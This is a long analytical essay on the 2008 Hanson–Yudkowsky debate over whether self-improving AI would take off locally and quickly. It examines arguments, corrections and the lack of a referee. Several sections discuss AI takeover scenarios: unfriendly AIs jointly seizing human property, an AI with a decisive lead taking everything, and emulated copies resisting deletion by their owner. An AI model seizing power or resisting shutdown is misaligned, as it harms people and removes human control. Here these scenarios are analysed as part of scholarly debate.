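Hanson compared minds to cities in a 2010 post that he and Yudkowsky placed among the 2008 chapters. Land in and around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there, so anyone who could design a better city from scratch might make a fortune and use it to design an even better one. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting many details right, and no deep theory of cities would replace that. He expected the same of minds, because their parts depend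 on each other too intricately for anyone to redesign them all at once.

Hanson's main example of progress through content was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written EURISKO. Cyc's staff were entering commonsense knowledge by hand, in a form a computer could reason with. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO but thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. On 1 December Hanson pointed out that Lenat had moved to Cyc because his work on EURISKO convinced him that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat's remedy was to enter enough knowledge by hand that the system could then read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable and admired the size and scope of what Cyc had collected. He argued that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, other serious projects should want to import Cyc's. But he admitted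 that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense, which gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count or check some simple logic, but the test would show that its statements about the world meant something only to the people reading them. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc.

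Hanson answered that the test was unfair, because a person could not hold a conversation either if all their words were replaced with random symbols. He added that computers already do many things chimpanzees cannot, so a chimpanzee's abilities need not come first. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak skill to start from.

Yudkowsky gave a good reason to doubt that a store of sentences amounts to understanding. Hanson's reply about conversation doesn't remove that doubt, since a person would still know what an apple is after losing the word. But Hanson had the better argument about content, because the failure of hand-entered sentences would not show that content is unimportant. An AI might still need an enormous amount of knowledge, acquired in some other way. To conclude from Cyc's weakness that a few deep insights would be enough, Yudkowsky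 needed to show that the right architecture could pick up this knowledge quickly and on its own.

Yudkowsky's example of a powerful insight was calculus, and Hanson didn't deny that some insights are that powerful. In a comment on 24 November, he suggested that the scope of insights probably follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few very broad ones. The broad ones give a lasting advantage. Both men could accept this description and still disagree about foom, because it leaves open how many broad insights remain to be found and whether one project would find several in a row.

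### Whether AIs could share what they learn

How local a takeoff is depends on how much projects share, because a discovery gives one project a lasting lead only if the others can't copy it. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be larger when a few crucial choices determine quality, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they need supplies from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the entire list and added a few factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He said he focused mostly on that one, and Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it.

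Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed that early humans had gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees, which Hanson attributed to the barrier between species. He asked what barrier would stop AIs from copying each other's discoveries, as people do. Yudkowsky answered on 3 December that AI programs store what they learn in incompatible forms, as the chess programs of the time did.

Hanson replied on 6 December, in a post called "Shared AI Wins", that most technologies start out like this. Inventors try many designs, and then the industry settles on a few standards, because people learn what works and benefit from using what others use. Companies selling software have much more reason to make their systems compatible than researchers at an AI conference do. He expected loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that could pool their improvements.

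This was a good answer to Yudkowsky's evidence, which came from a young field full of prototypes. But it doesn't settle the matter, because standards take time to form and would come too late if one AI took off while prototypes were still incompatible. The argument about sharing therefore depended on the argument about speed, and on how much commercial use of AI would come before a takeoff.

A project can also depend on others for its supplies. Yudkowsky accepted that no group had ever used computers to build better computers and leave the rest of the world behind, because everyone depended on outside chip factories and power companies. In "Total Nano Domination", on 27 November, he argued that a race becomes less stable as the competitors make more of what they need themselves. He imagined rival teams with factories that could build almost anything from atoms and emulated researchers who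 thought ten thousand times as fast as people. A lead of fifty minutes would then be worth almost a year of research, which might be enough for the leading team to find the next improvement before its rivals had the last one. He didn't expect this particular future, but offered it as a simpler case than AI.

Hanson responded with excerpts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that futurists keep imagining space colonies and factories that supply all their own needs, although modern wealth comes from specialization and trade. More automation need not mean more local production, since each group could automate one part of the work and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does its own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialized machines. Hanson replied that factories ship their parts over long distances and that nobody knew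 which pattern would prevail. Neither example is much evidence about an AI whose main product is better software, which needs hardly any shipping.

Carl Shulman, one of the debate's two guest authors, tried on 22 November to show how a leading emulation project could widen its lead. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire, the project can set copies of its best engineers to work on making emulations cheaper. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on the design, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

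ds/dt = h · e(s).

Shulman claimed that steady doubling would require a very particular e for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would set off an explosion of improvement. His equation doesn't imply this. With h fixed at ten times the level, the same events happen in the same order but ten times as fast, which could still be enough to win a race. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at a steady rate with any amount of hardware. Growth faster than exponential requires e to rise more than in proportion to s, and buying computers doesn't cause that.

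Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. A firm that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent customers would have paid for them, so it gets no discount by supplying itself. If firms gained much by buying from themselves at cost, he added, they would all merge into conglomerates, which in practice tend to be inefficient. James Miller, the other guest author, argued that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money to catch up.

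Shulman replied that until the technology goes on sale, only its owner can use it, so the owner gets a vastly better return on research spending than anyone else. He also thought the leader would have good reason to wait, since selling would risk leaking the secret. Shulman had the better argument on this point. Using the emulations has an opportunity cost, but that doesn't give a rival access to something that isn't for sale. The model left out how long the people running a project could keep such a secret while turning down enormous revenue.

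### What the evolution of brains shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns was that hominid brains had kept improving without slowing down. This suggests that better brains had not become steeply harder to find, but the inference assumes that selection pressure on brains stayed roughly constant.

On 10 December Hanson wrote that he had "yet to comprehend" this argument, but he didn't claim to have found a mistake in it. An editor given that comment by a qualified referee would normally ask the author for a clearer version. With only days left in the debate, Yudkowsky didn't produce one.

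A referee might have started by questioning the assumption that selection pressure was constant, because Yudkowsky himself cast doubt on it in his posts. On 24 November he wrote that natural selection had not sped up during hominid evolution, but in the same post he guessed that politics had increased the pressure for cleverness. A week later he allowed that selection on brain genes might have accelerated over the last few million years, perhaps because brains had begun to matter more for survival or for attracting mates. If so, stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as the problem became harder.

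It was also unclear which returns had failed to diminish. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans don't need a hundred times the computing power of chimpanzees, or a thousand times as many genes, to build things that chimpanzees never could. That suggests a modest change brought a large reward at one point in the history of one family of animals, but it doesn't show how the next change compares with the last. Hanson never directly engaged with Yudkowsky's inference. He explained the human lead by saying that chimpanzees had no way to acquire our innovations, which concerned how far ahead humans got, not how hard each improvement was to find.

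In 2013, Yudkowsky gave a narrower version of the argument in *New report*, which announced a longer paper. He explained that the growth of hominid brains should count as evidence that extra brain was bringing increasing returns in evolutionary fitness, presumably because the wiring had improved, but not as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. This would have made the argument easier to follow in 2008. It also shows how far the evidence is from the conclusion, because an animal's fitness depends on its rivals and surroundings as well as its intelligence, and none of these animals were redesigning their own brains.

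### AIs as a group

Yudkowsky's point that humans could not install an AI's improvements in their own brains did not depend on one AI taking the lead. In a comment on 27 November, he suggested that many AI projects might advance in step, trade their improvements, reach a compromise and take off together. AIs that did not care about people might then consume everything that people need to live. If he was right, humanity could lose everything even if Hanson was correct about locality. The argument therefore supported Yudkowsky's concern about safety but not the part of his forecast that Hanson disputed.

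Hanson answered that people and machines would share institutions. Large societies keep the peace through law and property rights, even among people who don't care about each other. On 7 December he wrote that emulations would refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. Humans would no longer earn much by working, but those who owned capital could live on its returns.

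Shulman had already attacked this idea in November. He argued that rulers often spare a weak group because they can trade with it or tax it, but that this reason disappears once the group's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping it alive. He added that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and killing a relatively prosperous minority, and that human owners of capital would be such a minority. He also described a server farm with millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, whose owner plans to delete them all after a new programming language makes their skills obsolete. Either the copies resist, which endangers human property, or their owner can control them well enough that they submit, in which case one project could use equally obedient copies to take over the world.

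Hanson rejected the choice. He wrote that ordinary people in poor cultures had accepted slavery, starvation and vast inequality, and that most of those cultures were not totalitarian. Owners of emulations could manage with milder measures, such as using devices that disable a body when its lease runs out, or introducing new versions gradually so that obsolete copies have no obvious moment to rebel. He thought these powers fell far short of what a world dictatorship would need.

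That is a fair reply to the story about Alice, but it weakens his argument from shared institutions. Hanson's list of things that past societies had accepted also included genocide. Property owners have often respected each other's rights while denying them to slaves or a persecuted minority, and their courts kept working. AIs could likewise keep contracts among themselves and stop recognizing those of humans. Hanson needed a reason why an attack on human property would frighten other owners. Similarity to humans might be a reason for emulations, which are copies of people, but it is harder to see what the reason would be for AIs that programmers had written from scratch.

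The two men also disagreed about whether such a conflict was inherent in the technology. In "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November, Hanson warned that any major invention can lead to a fight to the finish if enough people expect one. He said that anyone who thought AI was special therefore needed an argument that did not rest on this expectation. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people might gain 10 units by trading and 1,000 by taking everything, and so would take everything. Hanson accepted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but said he was still waiting for the argument that it would have such a lead.

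The payoffs are even less help with a group of AIs, because none has a decisive lead over the others. Each would have to consider whether the partners that had just helped it seize human property might turn on it next. Yudkowsky assumed they would reach a compromise but did not explain what would make them keep it.

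## Who was qualified to judge the argument

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, could each find the other's case weak by the standards of his own field. They spent a good part of the debate arguing about whose standards applied, and on 8 December they came close to asking someone else to judge.

### Three kinds of forecasting problem

The dispute went back to the Oxford conference, where Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his view of optimization ought to produce numbers. On 18 November, in "The Weak Inside View", he explained why he still didn't expect it to produce them, and divided forecasting problems into three kinds.

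When every part of a system behaves predictably, a forecaster can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view. Many everyday projects are less predictable but resemble earlier ones, and people tend to be too optimistic about them. For these he recommended the outside view, which means expecting roughly what happened in similar cases and ignoring the reasons the current one seems different. But he thought the outside view failed for events so new that the underlying causes had changed, because forecasters would argue about which past cases were similar. For such events he favoured the weak inside view, in which a forecaster reasons about causes and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and does so only when the support strongly favours one side.

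Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power. He wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because the trend depended on engineers who thought at human speed. If they thought a million times faster, progress ought to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much or whether it would still be exponential.

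This is a sensible warning about trends, but it doesn't show how far to trust the alternative. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a past case in which the two methods had given opposite forecasts, though he allowed that he might not know enough history. So he had no track record to offer for the weak inside view. The outside view has a track record, but mostly for ordinary projects. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, points out that taking the outside view of your own schedule corrects a known bias. That gives no general reason to expect eras of economic growth to keep following a pattern.

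### Vetted abstractions

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface trends and deep causes. On 19 November he wrote that everyone who thinks about something new has to ignore most of its details, and that which details to keep depends on the purpose. You need to know a hammer's length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils to work out how hard it hits. You only need to know that it is long and conducts electricity to see that you shouldn't hold it up in a lightning storm. Its texture and colour don't matter for either question, but they would if you wanted to hang it on a wall.

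Hanson preferred to analyze the creation of machine minds with concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth. He pointed out that thousands of researchers had vetted these concepts over decades, meaning that specialists had tested them on many earlier cases. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few others had used, so Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they worked.

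Yudkowsky replied that choosing an abstraction means deciding which things to group together, and that this can settle the conclusion in advance. Using one word for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI already goes most of the way toward concluding that they will behave alike. He compared two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates, by noting that it has killed other people or by knowing how its poison acts on the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

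Hanson answered that economics was relevant to Yudkowsky's own scenario, in which a system that depends mainly on its knowledge suddenly grows faster because of a new feedback loop. Growth economists had many concepts for such systems. That was a good reason to consult them, but it is less clear that their models could settle the dispute, and one of Hanson's own comments suggests they couldn't.

On 8 December Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of black boxes that behaved like humans but cost less. Hanson replied the next day that economists routinely assume people live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, so they usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. Yudkowsky objected that this left out an AI's ability to expand and redesign its own mind. Hanson said economists could model the parts of a mind as products that firms improve and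 sell, but added that he and Yudkowsky had been debating how easily anyone could improve those parts and how much the improvements would help. Economists could therefore describe the disagreement in their own terms, but they had no measurement that would settle it.

### Whether Hanson met his own standard

In "True Sources of Disagreement", the same post of 8 December, Yudkowsky accepted that untested concepts often fail, but he objected to the demand for vetting. He said that his argument concerned what happens when someone changes the design of a mind, which nobody had any experience of, and that if Hanson allowed only tested concepts, there was little left to discuss.

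Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson applied the rule evenly. He asked readers to compare his model of researchers running on their own chips with Hanson's 1998 paper on growth with machine intelligence. Both men had applied mathematics to a situation nobody had observed, and most economists would have dismissed both results. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's paper would at best match his model if readers ignored the conclusions of both and the paper's more professional presentation. He suspected that Hanson was asking him for more proof because of other objections to his premises or conclusions.

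He was partly right. Economists had long used production equations like Hanson's, but the crucial step, counting machines as workers, was about as new as anything in Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky's model, however, had less tested material around its new parts. It took one trend, in computer chips, and made it depend only on how long researchers had to think. A growth economist would ask about the other inputs to research, as Hanson did. He pointed out that laboratories such as Intel's trade off how many hours people work against their pay and experience, so a model in which only speed matters leaves out a great deal.

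On 9 December Yudkowsky described some tests he used in place of vetting. One was whether he could shorten an argument to fit on a T-shirt, which suggests that it doesn't need many details to be true at once. Another was how indignant he would feel if his analysis proved wrong. He also looked for "antipredictions", claims that sound bold only because people pay too much attention to a small part of the possibilities. For example, a man interviewed about a new lottery put his chances at 50%, since he would either win or not. Telling him he will lose sounds like a forecast but requires no special knowledge.

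Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the speed of a takeoff. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations in a week and a little under 10^19 in a century. He thought this range was so narrow that a takeoff would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He called this a naive version of the argument, and a referee would probably have agreed. Lottery odds can be calculated because the tickets are counted and equally likely, but nobody knows the possible range of takeoff times. The range from a week to a century also looks small only on Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from the Planck time to the age of the universe. Nearly every engineering project ever finished took between a week and a century.

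These tests may have helped Yudkowsky check his own thinking, but they couldn't replace outside review because nobody else could measure how indignant he would feel.

### The search for a referee

The comments under "True Sources of Disagreement" began with corrections from Hanson, who listed six points. He said, for example, that he had guessed a doubling time of a week to a month, not six months, and that any model of minds useful for forecasting world trends must leave out detail. Yudkowsky replied that he had found different doubling times in different places and would change his text.

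Hanson replied that most readers couldn't judge which of the two models was better vetted, so that was a job for the specialists who had spent decades testing models of how whole systems grow. He added that, besides appealing to their authority, he had given detailed reasons for rejecting Yudkowsky's model.

Yudkowsky asked whether they should consult James Miller, the economist who had written a guest post. He was happy to discuss Hanson's detailed reasons, but said he couldn't answer the charge of insufficient vetting until an economist told him which pieces counted as vetted, and on what evidence. He said he wouldn't necessarily trust the answer, because economists had only studied humans, but he would at least have some idea of the laws "under which I was being judged".

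Hanson wasn't sure Miller had done much research on growth, and suggested his own colleague Garett Jones, who specialized in intelligence and growth. By March 2010, according to Econlib (2010), Jones was working on a book about why a nation's IQ matters more than an individual's.

Yudkowsky was interested, but asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones. He said he avoided citing the researcher Peter Cheeseman for the same reason. Like Yudkowsky, Cheeseman believed that general AI would mostly not work until all the parts were in place, and would then improve as sharply as the step from chimpanzees to humans. Cheeseman had apparently thought of this before they met, but Yudkowsky had since told him some of his own views, so he wouldn't be "an unbiased choice of referee".

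Hanson replied that Jones had read his growth paper and liked it, but that the two had never discussed Yudkowsky's concepts. He had once sent Jones a link to Yudkowsky's 29 October post, "Economic Definition of Intelligence?", and he offered to email Yudkowsky the reply. Yudkowsky's last comment in the thread was "email reply looks fine".

That could mean that he had read Jones's reply and found nothing in it to disqualify Jones, or only that email suited him. The reply concerned an earlier post on how to define intelligence. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book reprints no verdict from Jones on foom, though it leaves out other people's comments and so would not include one he had posted in the original thread. But when Hanson restated his case on 10 December, he cited the chip expert Jed Harris and didn't mention Jones. *Less Wrong* readers later revisited the post in *Seq Rerun True Sources of Disagreement*,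 where they discussed Yudkowsky's passing remark that evolution had designed the retina backwards.

An editor might have hesitated over Jones because he was a colleague of Hanson's and already liked the rival paper. Jones could have told Yudkowsky which parts of growth theory had good evidence. He was less obviously qualified to say whether an AI could redesign itself, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky suggested adding a computer scientist. Two referees from different fields would have covered more of the argument.

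Economists have since reviewed work of this kind in public. Benjamin Jones wrote a signed review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He praised its balance and its use of various growth models, and discussed his comments with Davidson. Such a review would have given Yudkowsky much of what he asked for in 2008, but it might not have changed his mind. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey describes a recent paper by two leading growth economists and finds nothing particularly "AI" about its model, whose building blocks were familiar ten years earlier. This is much the same as Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes.

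### Credentials

Two days before the search for a referee, Yudkowsky wrote in "Is That Your True Rejection?" that people often cited his lack of a PhD when they dismissed his views on AI, but he doubted this was their real reason. He thought they heard something that resembled science fiction or a doomsday cult, rejected it at once and then looked for a justification. Nobody made the same objection when he wrote about human rationality.

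Yudkowsky also mentioned Eric Drexler, who had put forward a vision of nanotechnology and been told to come back with technical details or a PhD. Drexler spent six years producing both. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had asked for them didn't change their minds.

Hanson answered that a doubter may have several reasons at once. He thought it mattered whether Yudkowsky had a PhD, whether people with PhDs had reviewed his claims, and what they said. Since hardly anything persuades average people of an unusual idea, he advised Yudkowsky to address the experts who could endorse his work and build on it. He also criticized Yudkowsky for avoiding standard credentials, and said in the same comment that if Yudkowsky engaged with people who disagreed, there was always a chance they would convince him he was wrong.

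Yudkowsky and Hanson were mostly talking about different things. Yudkowsky was explaining what persuades strangers, and he may well have been right that a degree does little to persuade them. Hanson's point was that if a qualified reviewer reads an argument closely and finds no serious mistake, other people have more reason to believe it, whether or not they do. Drexler's experience only shows how his critics reacted, so it doesn't count against Hanson's point.

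The PhD Yudkowsky had in mind would not have helped much either. In a postscript, he offered to write and defend a philosophy thesis if a professor would let him skip the rest of the degree, but the subject was decision theory, so his examiners could have certified that he did original work without looking at the case for foom.

The disagreement continued after the debate. In *Belief Constraints*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with Hanson, Agnes Callard summarized a later book by Yudkowsky as arguing that the system is broken, so people should feel free to make their own assessments. As she understood him, Hanson agrees that the system is broken but doesn't think this frees people to judge for themselves. Yudkowsky did have a standard for critics, though, and later wrote that he would take notice of anyone who drew a different feedback loop from his and showed that it fit the historical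 evidence equally well.

### Guests and commenters as reviewers

The three guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller were the closest thing to outside reviews, but they were mostly about Hanson's scenario, since they all concerned brain emulations or the race to build them. They also appeared at least a week before Yudkowsky gave his full statement on 1 December. Shulman's objections about secrecy and property were among the best anyone made to Hanson. Neither guest wrote a post examining whether an AI written from scratch could improve itself explosively.

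Shulman also took part in the most technical exchange of the debate, in the comments on Hanson's post "Evolved Desires". Shulman and others had claimed that evolved creatures would fight terrible wars over the solar system, because evolution favours creatures that judge a gamble only by the average number of descendants it produces. Hanson responded by citing a 2003 paper by Hans-Werner Sinn as a counterexample. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to triple a population or cut it to a tenth. On average the population grows by 55%, but one success and one failure together leave only 30% of it. A lineage that keeps taking this gamble will almost certainly die out, so evolution favours creatures that maximize the expected logarithm of their growth, which makes them more cautious.

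Shulman answered that intelligent creatures could care directly about their total number of descendants and still see that caution works better in repeated gambles. Evolution would then not select against them, and they might still risk everything in a war they believed to be the last. Yudkowsky made a mistake with the logarithms and admitted it when Hanson objected. He eventually accepted Hanson's result for repeated, independent gambles but added, like Shulman, that evolution can't select between creatures that behave the same way. Hanson restated his claim modestly, saying it was not obvious that evolution would produce the reckless kind. The thread improved the argument, as good review should, but it was about war between evolved creatures and had little to do with foom.

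Ordinary commenters could also force a clearer argument. A reader named Tim Tyler kept objecting that chip engineers already used computers, so chip progress was already recursive. Yudkowsky called him "our strawman" but answered him with the post containing his chip equation, the most precise statement of recursion Yudkowsky gave in the debate. Tyler and Harris each pressed one point that interested them. Nobody was responsible for going through the whole argument, and a reader who noticed a gap elsewhere did not have to raise it.

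### Why they expected to agree

Both men believed that honest reasoners shouldn't need a referee to end a dispute like this one. They relied on a theorem by Robert Aumann. If two people start with the same prior beliefs and update them rationally, their probability estimates for an event must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Estimates are common knowledge when each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows his, and so on without end.

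Hanson had worked on disagreement for years. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson argued that typical human disagreements are not honest, because people favour their own judgment in a way they would criticize in others. They thanked Yudkowsky, among others, in the paper.

In "The Mechanics of Disagreement", on 10 December, Yudkowsky took his example of the tossed coin a step further. This time you are the one who puts heads at 80%, on evidence of 4:1, and an ideal reasoner who has heard your estimate replies that it now puts heads at 25%, or odds of 1:3. If r is the strength of the other reasoner's independent evidence, then

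4 × r = 1/3, so r = 1/12.

The other reasoner must have evidence that favours tails by twelve to one. You should therefore accept 25% as your own estimate, even though you haven't seen that evidence.

This assumes that the reasoner took your 80% at face value. In a second example, Yudkowsky supposed that it trusts you less and counts your evidence as only 2:1. To arrive at 25%, its own evidence must be 1:6, because 2:1 combined with 1:6 gives 2:6, or 1:3. If you think it was wrong to discount your evidence, you should combine your full 4:1 with its 1:6, which gives 4:6, or 40%.

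Yudkowsky instead wrote that you might bet on heads at 57%, and the figure appears in both the blog post and the version he and Hanson reprinted. The mistake changes which side of the bet you take, since at 40% you should expect tails. His sentence also gives the final odds as 2:6, but those are the other reasoner's odds and correspond to 25%.

A reader seems to have caught a related slip. In the comments, Yudkowsky admitted to being "just silly" when he changed an example from 90% and 9:1. If he had first converted 80% to 8:1, the 57% could be left over from that version, because combining 8:1 with 1:6 gives 8:6, or 57%. The discussion then moved on to the theorem itself.

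Some commenters doubted that the theorem applied to real people. One noted that it requires people to have the same prior beliefs and to want to share what they know. Another argued a year later that two people can honestly start from different assumptions or make different errors, with no known way to decide between them. He thought a debate should try to find those differences instead of producing immediate agreement. Hanson replied that if moving towards the other person's opinion would make you more accurate on average, it is irrational not to move. The commenter asked how far to move and what the average was over.

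*The Coin Guessing Game*, another post on the blog, suggests a rough check on whether people are following the theorem. Two players have hints of unknown quality about a coin and take turns guessing. If both reason properly, neither can predict the other's next guess, and players with weak, opposing hints should change their minds at least once. But neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed sides on foom, and any reader could have guessed which side the next post would support.

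Yudkowsky suspected that the real sources of a persistent disagreement are hard to put into words. They might be intuitions, professional habits, or patterns a person has learned to recognize. *Opacity Blocks Agreement*, a later *Overcoming Bias* post, similarly argues that people find it hard to use an opinion when they can't see how the other person reached it. Hanson returned to the question in *On Disagreement, Again*, where he took what he called a mixed, intermediate position.

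Yudkowsky gave an example of the problem in his post of 8 December. The day before, he had exhausted himself on a walk by asking why he believed what he did about how much of AI depends on large insights and how much on small details. This was close to Hanson's main question about architecture and content, and Yudkowsky didn't see how Hanson could have done that work for him. Two days later, Hanson quoted from the same post a passage about the flaws of the human brain, took it to be the answer, and found it unconvincing. Yudkowsky replied that the passage had nothing to do with the question, which was just what he had been thinking about that day.

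## What was corrected and revised, from the comments to the 2013 report

In his November list of what gives a competitor a large lead, Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's values and behaviour, and that a mind far more powerful than any other could still be friendly. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. He also worked many of the factors Yudkowsky suggested into the list. The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky contains only the edited list, so readers can't be sure who contributed each of its fifteen factors, though the entries on antitrust and shared values closely match Yudkowsky's suggestions.

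Other corrections were just as small. Yudkowsky changed the doubling time that Hanson had objected to, and it is a month in the printed post. On 5 December Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky worried more about a race between AI projects or about AIs turning on their makers. Yudkowsky said it was the second, and Hanson added a paragraph about that to his post. Yudkowsky also corrected himself in a note he added just after writing his long post of 1 December, admitting that he had too easily called the growth of human knowledge exponential, a habit of thought he traced to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

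They had more trouble with the word "recursive", because Yudkowsky's argument depended on it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post about researchers running on their own chips, Hanson pointed out two possible meanings. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, nobody can call a process recursive until they know that it accelerates. Many processes never accelerate, however, even though they are recursive in the second sense, a loop in which each factor helps the next. Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. By adding recursion, he meant changing y = F(t) into dy/dt = F(y), which can also slow growth. Hanson asked how Engelbart's team could then have been "not recursive enough", since an equation either has that form or doesn't. Yudkowsky then asked whether much more or much less computing power would change the progress of Intel's engineers tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson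 replied that he didn't know where Yudkowsky drew the line between the two.

This was progress, even though it ended in another question, because Yudkowsky had replaced a yes-or-no label with a quantity someone could in principle measure. But he didn't restate his December argument in those terms, so readers who skipped the comments missed the better version.

On 6 December, five days after praising Cyc, Hanson explained that by "info" he meant any content that helps a mind focus its attention well, such as a baby's inborn expectations about which patterns to look for, rather than facts such as Paris being the capital of France. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and gave the example of knowing to look for causal structure in the environment. That is very close to what Hanson had called content. Some of their central disagreement was therefore about labels,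 although neither man pointed this out in his closing posts. They still disagreed in substance, because Hanson thought an AI would have to inherit large amounts of what people already know, while Yudkowsky thought a well-designed one could get by with a few teachers and a supply of data.

### How fast the takeoff had to be

The largest revision concerned speed. On 10 December Hanson tried to put numbers on Yudkowsky's claim, which he understood to be that one AI would go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this meant its ability, measured by something like economic output, would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. The world has roughly 10^10 people, so an AI that could overpower it would need about 10^10 times the capacity of one person, and it would start far below one person. Growing by a factor of 10^20 in a week takes about 66 doublings,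 or one every two and a half hours.

Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined that it might take years to push the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before reaching nanotechnology, and then improve further. The next day he allowed for a two-year takeoff.

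The average doubling times show how much this changes:

| Version | Growth | Time taken | Each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's reading of the claim | 10^20 | a week | 2.5 hours |
| The same growth in a two-year takeoff | 10^20 | two years | 11 days |
| Yudkowsky's rise to nanotechnology, if that took two years | 10^2 to 10^6 | two years | 5 weeks to 3½ months |
| Hanson's guess for the next growth mode | – | – | a week to a month |

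Even the enormous growth Hanson had in mind would be no faster than the growth he expected from the world economy if it were spread over two years. He could hardly still object to the rate, only to the idea that only one project would grow that fast.

The account in stages was mostly a clarification. On 1 December Yudkowsky had already compared a new AI to a baby that its programmers would have to push along until it could make substantial improvements to itself. But Hanson had good reason for his reading. On 7 December he summarized the claim as one AI growing within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, and the next day Yudkowsky quoted that summary and defended the timescale without disputing the rest.

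Yudkowsky conceded more with the two-year version. If a takeoff lasts a week, nobody has time to react. Hanson pointed out that if it lasts two years and the AI becomes visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". This added a premise about secrecy, and Hanson had been arguing since November that information leaks. Yudkowsky kept his forecast but retreated to a weaker claim as the one he had to defend. He made this change in the middle of a list, four days before the last post. An editor would probably have asked him to start from the weaker claim and support the new premise.

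### How the exchange stopped

Hanson ended "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, by asking what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights into AI architecture, and why Yudkowsky couldn't share his clues if he had any. Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", he wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument but that there wasn't much there. Yudkowsky answered with "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of positions without reasons. Under architecture, he noted that the blog had not yet addressed the point much. Hanson had said everything depended on this point, so the exchange closed with Yudkowsky's central claim stated but hardly defended. Yudkowsky's final post, on 15 December, was about what a person should do with unlimited power.

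The debate had produced clear agreement on what makes a lead large or small and on the many things besides recursion that determine an innovation's effect.

Yudkowsky had also narrowed his claim about diminishing returns. In a comment on 10 December, he said that mind design might well reach diminishing returns eventually, but that evolution hadn't reached them by the time it produced humans. He argued that progress would continue past the human level because human thinking has visible flaws, and guessed that removing them would make the mental part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

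Hanson and Yudkowsky dropped other matters for lack of time. Yudkowsky never published an answer to his question about how much of AI depends on large insights. Hanson had asked why testing an AI near human level would reveal nothing useful about its later values, but in his final list Yudkowsky wrote only that testing wasn't sufficient. Hanson said he would consider a post on whether poor AIs would overturn the property claims of rich humans, but the debate chapters don't include one. The dispute about chip designers and the plan for a referee also stayed open.

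Neither man offered a bet or a dated forecast that readers could soon check in these three closing posts. Hanson came closest when he advised watching for a transition lasting several years at some point in the next century. Yet on 5 December he had suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might persuade AI developers of a danger better than publicity for one solution would. Winning a bet on an unfriendly foom would have been of little use to Yudkowsky, but the two could have bet on something smaller, such as whether AI companies would be trading parts of their systems within ten years.

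### The vote, the summary and the ebook

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. It focused on locality and dropped the earlier mention of weeks or hours. It was also easier to accept than foom, because a leading group of companies could gain a much larger share than the early industrialists had without taking over the world.

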